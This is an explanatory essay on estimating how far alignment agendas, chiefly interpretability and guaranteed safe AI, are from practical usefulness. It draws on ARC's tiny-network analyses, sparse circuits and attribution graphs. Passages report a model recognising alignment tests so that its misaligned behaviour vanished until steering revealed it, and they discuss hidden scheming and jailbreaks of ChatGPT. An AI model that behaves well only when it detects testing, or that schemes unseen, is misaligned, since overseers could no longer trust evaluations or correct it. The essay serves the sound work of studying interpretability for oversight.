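# Judging how far an alignment research agenda is from practical usefulness

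## What is being estimated when someone asks how far off an agenda is?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. Much of this work is organised into research agendas, each with a stated goal and a rough plan for reaching it. An agenda's end state is the finished result it aims for, such as a full explanation of every computation in a neural network, or an AI system with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Some end states are easy to picture, but the work needed to reach them from today's methods is much harder to picture, and the people closest to it mostly describe it in qualitative terms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls the near-complete reverse-engineering of networks "far out of reach". OpenAI's *Understanding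 neural networks through sparse circuits* describes "a long path" to the same goal. Neither phrase gives a length of time, so a funder could read either as five years or fifty.

### Three agendas with a clear goal

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a network until it does well on its task, and nobody writes down the methods it ends up using. The ambitious version of the agenda aims to recover all of those methods. This would help with safety when behaviour alone cannot settle a question. For example, a model that behaves well in a test because it has good aims gives the same answers as one that behaves well because it has detected the test. Leo Gao of OpenAI makes this case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and compares the gain to a programmer moving from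 printing out parts of a program's state to using a debugger. Gao also concedes that the field has no watertight definition of "full understanding", so even the agenda's end goal is not precisely defined.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated property, called the specification, for every input in a stated range. For a neural network, the property might be that no change to a photograph below a certain size will make the network misread a stop sign. In the end state, engineers would have such proofs for the large networks that companies deploy, and for properties that matter to safety. They could then rule out failures, which testing cannot do because it may miss some. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions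 within a day.

Guaranteed safe AI, the agenda that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, moves the proof from claims about a network's outputs, such as "the controller never commands more than 40 volts", to claims about their consequences, such as "nobody gets hurt". Proving a claim about consequences takes a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. If the agenda succeeded, a powerful AI system would come with a proof of safety relative to that model, or with a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. Its developers could then meet the kind of standard that already applies to aircraft and nuclear power plants.

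### Distance, time, odds and value

Research distance is the amount of research still needed before an agenda's results are useful in practice. It is a quantity of work, so its natural unit is something like the researcher-year. Calendar time follows only once someone adds a rate. If D is the research distance and r(t) the rate at which the field gets through the work at time t, the wait T is the solution of

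∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt = D,

which for a constant rate is just T = D/r. An agenda 300 researcher-years from use needs ten years with thirty people on it, if the work divides neatly. With nobody on it the wait never ends. AI systems that do research raise r, and they leave D alone except where a new tool makes part of the work unnecessary.

In practice people quote the two together. One commenter on Gao's essay suggested that "promising" should mean able to lead somewhere given ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. That standard is sensible, but it depends on both D and r, so two people could agree on the state of the science and still disagree about whether an agenda is promising.

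Whether anyone can reach the goal at all is a separate question. Gao writes that full understanding "might not even be possible", and a critic in the comments argued that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold. According to the critic, even a perfect answer to one narrow question requires an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. If the critic is right, full understanding is unreachable, but some useful result short of it may be quite near.

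An agenda's value is separate from its odds of success and the amount of work it needs. Gao's case for the ambitious version rests on the size of the payoff, and a large enough payoff can justify work that is both long and likely to fail. "A long shot" can mean poor odds or a lot of work, and a funder should respond differently to each, because more staff speeds up an agenda that is merely laborious but doesn't help one that is impossible.

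### Useful compared with what?

A result is practically useful when it does a task that developers or overseers of real AI systems need done, and does it better than the simplest available alternative, called the baseline. The DeepMind team gives an example. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction corresponding to this recognition from the model's internal activity, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 percent. This was useful because the audit needed to detect such behaviour and the ordinary tests had failed to do so.

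The winning direction, however, came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the enormous effort the field had put into them. They rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Work with model internals was therefore practically useful on this task, even without its most elaborate tool.

This standard can seem harsh for a young method. A participant in the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) was happy to see "industrial policy", meaning subsidy for a method that cannot yet compete, so long as everyone still cared about the final comparison. That seems right, because a lost comparison is evidence that a gap remains but is little evidence about whether more work would close it. Baselines also improve, so an agenda can move further from usefulness even in a year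 when its own results improve.

Some agendas produce useful results along the way, and others only when complete. Interpretability looks like a clear case of the first kind. Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped for full reverse-engineering and now expects less. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, says the newer view is that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help, provided that other techniques fill the gaps.

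The 2023 dialogue contains a good argument against taking such percentages at face value. Small early language models already achieve most of the text-prediction performance of much stronger ones. One participant estimated, roughly, that an explanation covering less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. Everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous could be in the unexplained 2 percent. Another participant replied that the difference probably comes from a few crucial places, which a partial explanation might well cover, but accepted that one popular hope, listing every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive, would need something like 99.9 percent.

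Whether a partly finished agenda is useful depends on what it is used for. Spotting a suspicious concept is valuable at 90 percent completion, while certifying that no such concept exists is valuable only when the work is very nearly complete. Guarantees about AI in the open world also become useful late. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and a model that omits one route to harm supports no guarantee about that route. In a narrow setting, where engineers can list the relevant effects, guarantees could become useful much sooner. For example, a proof about one small network is worth having if somebody depends on that network.

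### Two maps

A picture of the end state gives people a way to test for success, but they also need a list of steps to estimate the work involved. Sometimes the list is easy to write. The Human Genome Project aimed to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA, a countable target, and laboratories already had a method of reading them at a cost they could measure. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences outlined the goals in 1988, and planners projected that the project would take 15 years and cost $3 billion.

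The Human Genome Project's planners forecast its length and cost well. The project ran from 1990 to 2003, two years less than planned, and NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*, a history by the US genome institute, puts the true cost close to the projection. The yearly US budgets in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to about $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, unadjusted for inflation, which is still close to the projection given how early it was made. The forecast held up partly because of a deliberate effort to improve sequencing methods along the way.

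Even here, the average cost per letter was a poor predictor of what the hardest letters would cost. When NHGRI (2003) announced that the project had achieved all its goals, the sequence covered 92 percent of the genome. Most of the remainder was complex or highly repetitive DNA that existing methods could not read, and another consortium filled the last gaps only in March 2022. Biologists could use the 92 percent during those 19 years.

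In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They pieced it together from several animals and recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical contacts. The work took 15 years, much of it done with coloured pens on printed micrographs, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). As with genome sequencing, the cost of mapping has since fallen. The report estimates it at $16,500 per neuron for the worm and roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish.

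Many scientists hailed the diagram as a blueprint for the flow of signals in the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025). It did not work as one because it lacks the strength and timing of each connection, and often whether the connection excites or inhibits. David Dalrymple, later the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recognized this in 2011 and compared a connectome to a circuit schematic that shows only the wires. Dalrymple planned to collect the missing data at MIT by perturbing single neurons thousands of times and recording the effects. The forum post *Whole Brain Emulation* (2021) gives Dalrymple's forecast of a 76 percent chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and a 99.8 percent chance by January 2020. Dalrymple left the project in 2012, and later said that a million dollars of seed money would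 have kept it going. In 2025, Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* still described the simulation as an open problem.

A lack of funding explains part of that miss, because some of the work was never done. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, also blame a lack of suitable data for the failure of the simulations. But the problem turned out to be bigger than the wiring diagram suggested. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and measured the response across 23,433 pairs, two thirds of all pairs in the head. A model built from the wiring diagram predicted the sizes of these responses worse than guessing the average every time would have. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the data helped, though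 agreement stayed poor. Some of the signals travelled outside the wiring, because neurons also release peptides, which drift to cells they have no wired connection to. An estimate of the remaining work based on counting synapses would have omitted these signals.

Researchers have since made progress. The same Princeton group trained a model on part of the new recordings while letting signals pass only along the worm's actual connections. The Transmitter reported that the model predicted the remaining responses, while a version with scrambled wiring did poorly. Newer simulations also reproduce the worm's zigzag crawl. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues list inferring function from structure as unsolved, and Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) still call the exact relationship between wiring, activity and behaviour unresolved in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*.

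The wiring diagram has proved more useful for the fruit fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a fly's 172,433 neurons in a simulated body without any training. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18 percent when the connections were shuffled. However, the simulation needed fixed rules for turning odours into nerve signals and nerve signals into steps, and only seven of the 15 known pathways tested met criteria written down beforehand. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In a model of the fly's learning centre, the real wiring beat a shuffled version by 0.09 in retention accuracy, but lost by the same margin once Liu restricted the unmeasured properties of the neurons to values consistent with independent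 data.

Unlike researchers studying the worm, developers of an artificial network have every connection strength and can run, stop and alter the network at will, so they start with the kind of data whose absence delayed the worm simulations. Haspel and colleagues treat a faithful simulation as the first step and an account in terms of memory or decision-making as the eventual aim. Ambitious interpretability starts with roughly the simulation that the worm project still hopes to achieve, and nobody knows how many steps come after that.

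### Who pays for a wrong estimate

Misjudging an agenda's distance from usefulness does harm in either direction. If funders overestimate the distance, they underfund the agenda, and a cheap experiment of the kind Dalrymple proposed waits a decade. Underestimating it leads to projects like the Human Brain Project, which won about 1 billion euros from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain and missed its goals. According to Asterisk, brain simulation still carries a stigma as a result.

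Researchers who misjudge how far off an agenda is can lose years of work. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Defenders of ambitious interpretability worry instead that the field will abandon the one approach that might still work when a model has learned to hide what it is doing. Laboratories face the same uncertainty when they plan. A laboratory may finish a model with no adequate way to check it if it counts on a method that arrives late, or build its oversight around weaker tools if it rules the method out.

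Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some threshold of risk, developers should have to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees. If a regulator demands such guarantees decades before anyone can produce them, it will either halt deployment or collect certificates backed by little evidence. If it assumes the guarantees will never be possible, it will write its rules around testing, and developers will have little reason to offer anything stronger.

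## How much of a neural network can be fully explained?

How far off complete interpretability is depends on what counts as an explanation, and researchers use the phrase "full understanding" for several different achievements.

### What "full understanding" might mean

The most intuitive test of a full explanation is whether it lets a person answer any question about the model, such as why it gave a certain answer or what it would do with an input nobody has tried. This test is hard to use. One wrong answer proves that the person's understanding is incomplete, but the questions never run out, so it can't be proved complete.

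OpenAI uses a narrower criterion that an experiment can check. Its researchers choose one behaviour and look for the circuit, the part of the network that produces it. The circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they remove everything else, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when they remove only the circuit. Meeting both conditions shows that the researchers have found the right components, but not that anybody understands them, since a tangle of ten thousand connections could also pass.

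The most exact definition comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026. ARC treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights (the numbers set by training) rather than measured by running it on examples. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. If a network has to choose among ten positions, "10 percent" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis.

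ARC therefore needs a way to grade estimates, and it has two. The practical one compares the estimate with random sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the results. A good mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given suitable hints about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. A summary of an ARC talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

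The more demanding grade, surprise accounting, measures coincidences in bits. A check that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of coming out as it did adds k bits, so guessing one coin toss correctly adds one bit and guessing ten adds ten. The total is the bits from all the checks in the explanation, plus whatever surprise remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood when this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The idea is that training can account for only so many coincidences, so an explanation that relies on more of them leaves out why they occur together.

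This definition doesn't require a human to follow the argument. An algorithm could produce an excellent estimate that no person could read. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". Someone who wants humans to understand the model and someone who wants to reliably predict when it will fail could therefore disagree about whether ARC had succeeded.

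### Ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Each network reads the numbers one at a time and keeps a running state in a few hidden neurons. At every step, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous state and the new number, then outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. At the end, the network scores each position and picks the one with the highest score. A network with d hidden neurons and a sequence of n numbers has d + d² + nd parameters, which gives the three sizes below.

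| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in sequence | Accuracy | Best version built by hand | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | wrong about 1 time in 13,000 | 100% | understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, using 22 hidden neurons | partly understood |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second largest is the smaller one. Let Δ be the score for x₁'s position minus the score for x₀'s position. A perfect network would make Δ positive whenever x₀ is larger and negative whenever x₁ is larger. ARC wanted to show from the weights why the trained network almost always does so.

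Picture every possible pair of numbers as a point on a plane. Because each neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, the plane divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and inside each wedge Δ follows a single formula:

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with a₀ and a₁ both positive.

Four of the six wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and in each of these, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that Δ has the right sign. The other two straddle the line, one on each side of the origin. In those two, the network would be perfect if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and in the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

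The error rate follows from that small mismatch. In the straddling wedges, the boundary where the network changes its answer tilts away from the correct line by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. The network is wrong only in the two slivers between the boundary and the line, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. ARC's random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the slivers contain a share of

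1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

of them. The measured error rate is very close to this. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision, and the deduction took a handful of operations.

The surprise account is also short, at about 40 bits. ARC began by rescaling the neurons, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged and adds no bits. It then checked the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons was larger or smaller than 1 in size. Those 14 yes-or-no results add 14 bits. Finding which coefficient was larger in each of the four one-sided wedges added another 4. The network shows agreement to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two wedges, which adds 11 bits for each, or 22 in total. The calculation then predicts the accuracy almost exactly, so almost no surprise remains.

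ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since bringing those coefficients so close together probably took some optimisation, but ARC inferred the amount and did not measure it. The analysis also shows how to build a perfect version by hand, which is arguably better evidence of understanding. In that version, one neuron ends up holding x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and zero otherwise, the other does the same for x₀ − x₁, and the output depends on which neuron is active.

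### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC explained the 10-parameter network by going through its wedges one at a time, but this approach becomes impractical as the sequence gets longer. Each extra number makes the network deeper, and the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The checks would soon take more bits than storing the weights. Training can't have put in more optimisation than the weights can hold, so an explanation that long wouldn't count as full understanding. It would also take more computation than sampling.

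For the 32-parameter network, ARC shortened the list by exploiting approximate symmetries, where different parts of the network do nearly the same thing. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so use different amounts of computation. These roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but says this is less clear than for the smaller one.

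The 432-parameter network is too deep for that approach, so ARC looked for neurons whose values have a recognisable meaning. Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly isolated unit. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it, so their sum is the current maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 build on this pair. Each computes the maximum of all the numbers so far except one particular recent number, minus the latest number. These leave-one-out maximums are useful because the one that omits the largest number equals the second-largest, which the network has to locate, while the rest all equal the largest. ARC built a network by hand with all ten leave-one-out maximums, and it reached 99 percent accuracy, better than the trained one.

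ARC gives three reasons why this falls short of understanding. First, its analysis covers 5 hidden neurons that have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 have many. Second, ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of the hand-built network, which may therefore solve the problem in a different way. Third, the descriptions of the neurons are approximate, with larger errors for the more complex neurons, and ARC has no account of the errors' combined effect. As a result, nobody could use the analysis to produce a good estimate of the 95.3 percent.

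ARC published the network as a challenge. A solution must be as accurate as sampling when given the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's error over the altered networks. ARC would consider success on this network, or on most of the other larger networks in the collection, a major research breakthrough.

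Several readers took up the challenge on the forum where ARC had cross-posted it. One found that the values of four neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in those neurons, but the reader had not yet examined ten of the others. Another, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy. Keane later noticed that the pattern of active neurons becomes quite stable after a large number arrives, so a single linear operation can replace many of the network's steps.

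Volunteers made these advances in describing the network, but largely by observing its neurons as it runs. ARC's test requires deriving the same facts from the weights. ARC's next publications dealt with random networks, and the page for its 2026 contest on AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform, still describes methods for trained networks as "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

Even a 432-parameter network is hard to explain. ARC argues that language models can easily do the same tasks as these small networks, so understanding the networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This is persuasive if "fully" is meant strictly. It is less persuasive for a less complete understanding, because a language model may find the second-largest number in a different and perhaps tidier way. A small network has to fit its solution into 16 neurons, which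 could make it more tangled than the corresponding part of a larger model.

### Why random networks turned out easier

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. They set the weights at random and tried to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The estimate has to be for that particular network, so a general theory of random networks is not enough.

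The method starts from a description of the input distribution and works out, layer by layer, how the distribution of the neurons' values changes, without ever running the network on an input. The description begins with averages and the correlations between pairs of neurons, which would be enough if the values followed a bell curve exactly. Further terms, called cumulants, record departures from the bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

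For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs computation proportional to n²/ε² to get a typical error of ε. The new method needs computation proportional to n/ε² once the target error is small enough, so its advantage grows with width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computation. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an even greater advantage for rare events. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about an event much rarer than 1 in N. With similar computation, the new method sometimes estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer than 1 in N to within 30 percent.

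ARC cares about this because a method that reads probabilities off the weights could reveal rare misbehaviour that testing had missed. However, an explanation of a model's performance might not include such behaviour. A contributor to the forum discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's Agenda: Finding Explanations* pointed out that a model's hidden scheming does not affect its performance in training. The search for explanations must therefore cover the scheming without wasting effort on countless other details that do not affect performance either. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that the group has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

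Trained networks are also harder for a more basic reason. The method works on wide random networks because their neurons' activations stay close to a bell curve, so a few correction terms are enough. Training can make particular high-order departures from that curve important, and someone has to specify which ones the algorithm should track. ARC hopes to supply this information as "advice" that it updates with each step of training. It compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, which must be followed by a proof that each step preserves the result. ARC does not yet have this inductive step and expects it to be much more difficult. Even for random networks, the current methods break down as the networks get deeper, according to the contest page on AIcrowd.

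### Training networks to be easier to read

Researchers can try to train simpler networks instead of explaining tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number kept from the full set. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread one concept across many neurons.

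To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, the team searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still perform it when every other component was frozen at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. They also passed the test of necessity and sufficiency.

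Gao and colleagues could draw the whole circuit for quotation marks, which has just 9 connections, in one diagram. An early layer produces one signal wherever a quotation mark opens a string, and another whose sign shows whether the mark is single or double. Much later, an attention step, which lets a language model fetch information from earlier in the text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

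Their account of a second circuit passed a harder test by predicting the model's mistakes. The circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should become too weak to work in a very long list. The team tried long lists, and the model did fail on them. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they use a similar mechanism. Predicting behaviour on new inputs is close to what the person who can answer any question could do, but this account covers only a small part of the model.

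Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand and spent roughly one researcher-day on each. This is one of the few estimates of how long an explanation takes, but it would be a mistake to extrapolate from it, because they chose circuits that looked simple and nobody knows how many circuits a model contains. The difficulty also rises quickly. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher might find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and another 1,217 run through components that the written explanation leaves out. The team thinks this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

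The other obstacle is computation. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Better engineering could remove some of this excess, but the team thinks that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. The team also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. No company would build a frontier model that needed so much extra computation, so the method can't provide a fully explained frontier model even if every circuit in a sparse model turns out to be readable.

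Training sparse models might still help explain dense ones indirectly. The team trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their internal activity. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The team suggests training a bridged model on one important area, such as deception, and leaving the rest of the dense model unexplained.

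Leo Gao (2025) wrote in a forum post introducing the paper that the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked in reply how the method would scale to larger circuits, since the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The paper does not settle this, and it acknowledges that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit what ambitious interpretability could achieve.

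### Partial traces of a production model

Anthropic's researchers have instead looked for partial explanations of a model that people were using. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or rhyming words. For a given prompt, they graphed how the active features influence one another and the output, then trimmed the graph to its most important parts.

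One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The two-step explanation is correct, but it is incomplete even for this one-word answer, because the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

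Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call that figure hard to pin down. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were satisfying. They also say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the model has been explained. The graphs contain uninterpreted "error nodes" for activity that the substitute model fails to reproduce. They also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

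Some of these gaps have narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. Gao and colleagues say this work made progress but doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because many attention components share the same job.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July 2026, found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, control and reason with. According to the paper's summary, relayed by the feed service RSS Parrot, these sit on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". Asking a model to describe its thinking may therefore be a good way to learn about the small set, but explaining the rest will take other tools.

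### Why parameter counts do not measure the distance

We can't use these results to estimate how much work it would take to fully explain a large model. A model with a trillion parameters is about 2.3 billion times as large as ARC's 432-parameter network, but scaling up by that ratio requires knowing how much work the small network takes, and ARC has not finished explaining one. The work also doesn't increase smoothly with size, even among the small networks ARC has tried. Going from 10 parameters to 32 and then to 432 required a different approach each time, and ARC expects the largest network to need a combination of these approaches that an algorithm can carry out.

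The random networks show even more clearly that size is a poor measure of how hard a network is to explain. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, each has about 330,000 weights, more than 750 times as many as the unsolved AlgZoo network. Yet Wu and colleagues can estimate the average output of such a network with less compute than sampling requires. A network is hard to explain mostly because of the structure it gains in training, and nobody has a good way to measure that structure.

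Shared structure could make a large model much easier to explain than the ratio suggests. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition features for written sums and for different tasks that require adding. Explaining those features once would explain part of every such task. Gao and colleagues think that the same circuit patterns may recur in sparse and dense models of all sizes. The long lists that caused errors in both kinds of model are modest evidence for this. If the patterns do recur, a catalogue of them from small models would save a lot of work on large ones.

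Interactions between parts, however, make a full explanation harder. Ten times as many parts make about a hundred times as many pairs, and an explanation of each part alone leaves out what the pairs do together. Lindsey and colleagues report that almost every prompt they investigated involved several mechanisms working in parallel, sometimes in competition. In one attempt to trick the model into a harmful answer, separate circuits promoted complying and refusing. An overseer who knew both circuits could not predict whether the model would comply on the next attempt without also knowing their strengths precisely. Small errors in an explanation therefore matter, and ARC already had trouble with accumulated approximation errors in a network of 16 neurons.

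Automation could change how much work every step takes. The forum post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that groups the features in Anthropic-style graphs with little human help, though its reported scores come from just two circuits about capital cities. ARC is counting on a much stronger form of automation, a search that finds explanations the way training finds networks. Paul Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes this as a bet that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand. Training now finds far more complicated patterns, and perhaps a process similar to training could explain those too.

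If Christiano's bet is right, the work of explaining a model should be compared with the computation used to train it, and a trillion parameters need not be an obstacle. If it is wrong, explanation could fall further behind with each new generation of models, however many researchers work on it. Christiano, who now runs ARC, thinks the chance that the bet is right is less than 50-50, and he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

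## Which milestones show that interpretability is getting closer to use?

A milestone is an observable result, specified in advance, that should change an estimate of how much research remains before interpretability is useful in practice. Interpretability produces many striking results, but they can come as easily when a lot of work remains as when little does. A result is evidence that the goal is near only if it is much more likely to occur when the goal is near than when it is far away.

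### How far one result should move an estimate

Suppose a funder sees a 20 percent chance that useful interpretability is near, meaning that it needs at most some fixed amount of further work, such as 200 researcher-years. In odds, that is 1 to 4. When a result arrives, the funder should multiply the odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result if near) / P(result if far)

A result that the funder would expect 90 percent of the time if the goal were near and 60 percent of the time if it were far has a ratio of 1.5. It changes the odds to 1.5 to 4, which raises the chance that the goal is near to only 27 percent. A result expected 50 percent of the time if the goal were near and 5 percent if it were far has a ratio of 10. It changes the odds to 10 to 4 and raises the chance to 71 percent. The second result is harder to achieve but is the better milestone, even though it would appear only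 half the time when the goal is near.

The same calculation applies when an expected result doesn't arrive on time. The funder's 20 percent should fall to 6 percent if the easier result is missing, but only to 12 percent if the harder one is. Missing an easy milestone should therefore change the funder's estimate a lot, even though reaching it would change the estimate little.

Nobody can measure how likely a result would be if the goal were near or if it were far, and people tend to forget the second probability. It is high when the task is easy, when researchers picked the example that worked, or when a much simpler method would have done as well. Comparing the new method with a strong baseline tests for the last of these directly, so beating the baseline is stronger evidence of progress than the same score reported alone.

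### Five tiers of rigour

The researcher Stephen Casper, a persistent critic of the field's standards, proposed a ranking in 2024 that fits this test well.

| Tier | Casper's name for it | What the researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pontification | Looked at some results and asserted an interpretation |
| 2 | Basic science | Used the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, that came true |
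| 3 | Streetlight or toy demonstration | Done a useful kind of task, but in an artificial or hand-picked case |
| 4 | Useful engineering | Done a useful task in a way that competes with or beats other techniques |
| 5 | Net safety benefit | Shown that the method reduces risk more than it helps to make AI more capable |

Work on the lowest tier is easy to produce even when the goal is far off. For example, researchers often have a language model label a network's features by reading the texts that activate them, but these labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that picks out Italian subject matter almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

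The second tier includes OpenAI's sparse model, whose bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted failures on long lists. Casper put Golden Gate Claude on the third tier. Anthropic's researchers made this version of Claude by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned the bridge constantly. This control was impressive, but nobody needed it, and the researchers had chosen a feature they already knew would work.

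Casper thought in 2024 that the field had barely reached the fourth tier. His main example was a study in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to strong human players, who improved. That would have been hard to do any other way. Casper found nothing on the fifth tier.

A result can also fall in the ranking later, when somebody tries a better baseline. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues used a network's features to stop a small classifier from relying on gender, without any data that separated gender from the trait they wanted it to predict. Casper admired this work, but other researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also did well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and is therefore less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but still thinks interpretability is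 one of very few approaches that could handle them at all.

### Sparse autoencoders and the scores that improved

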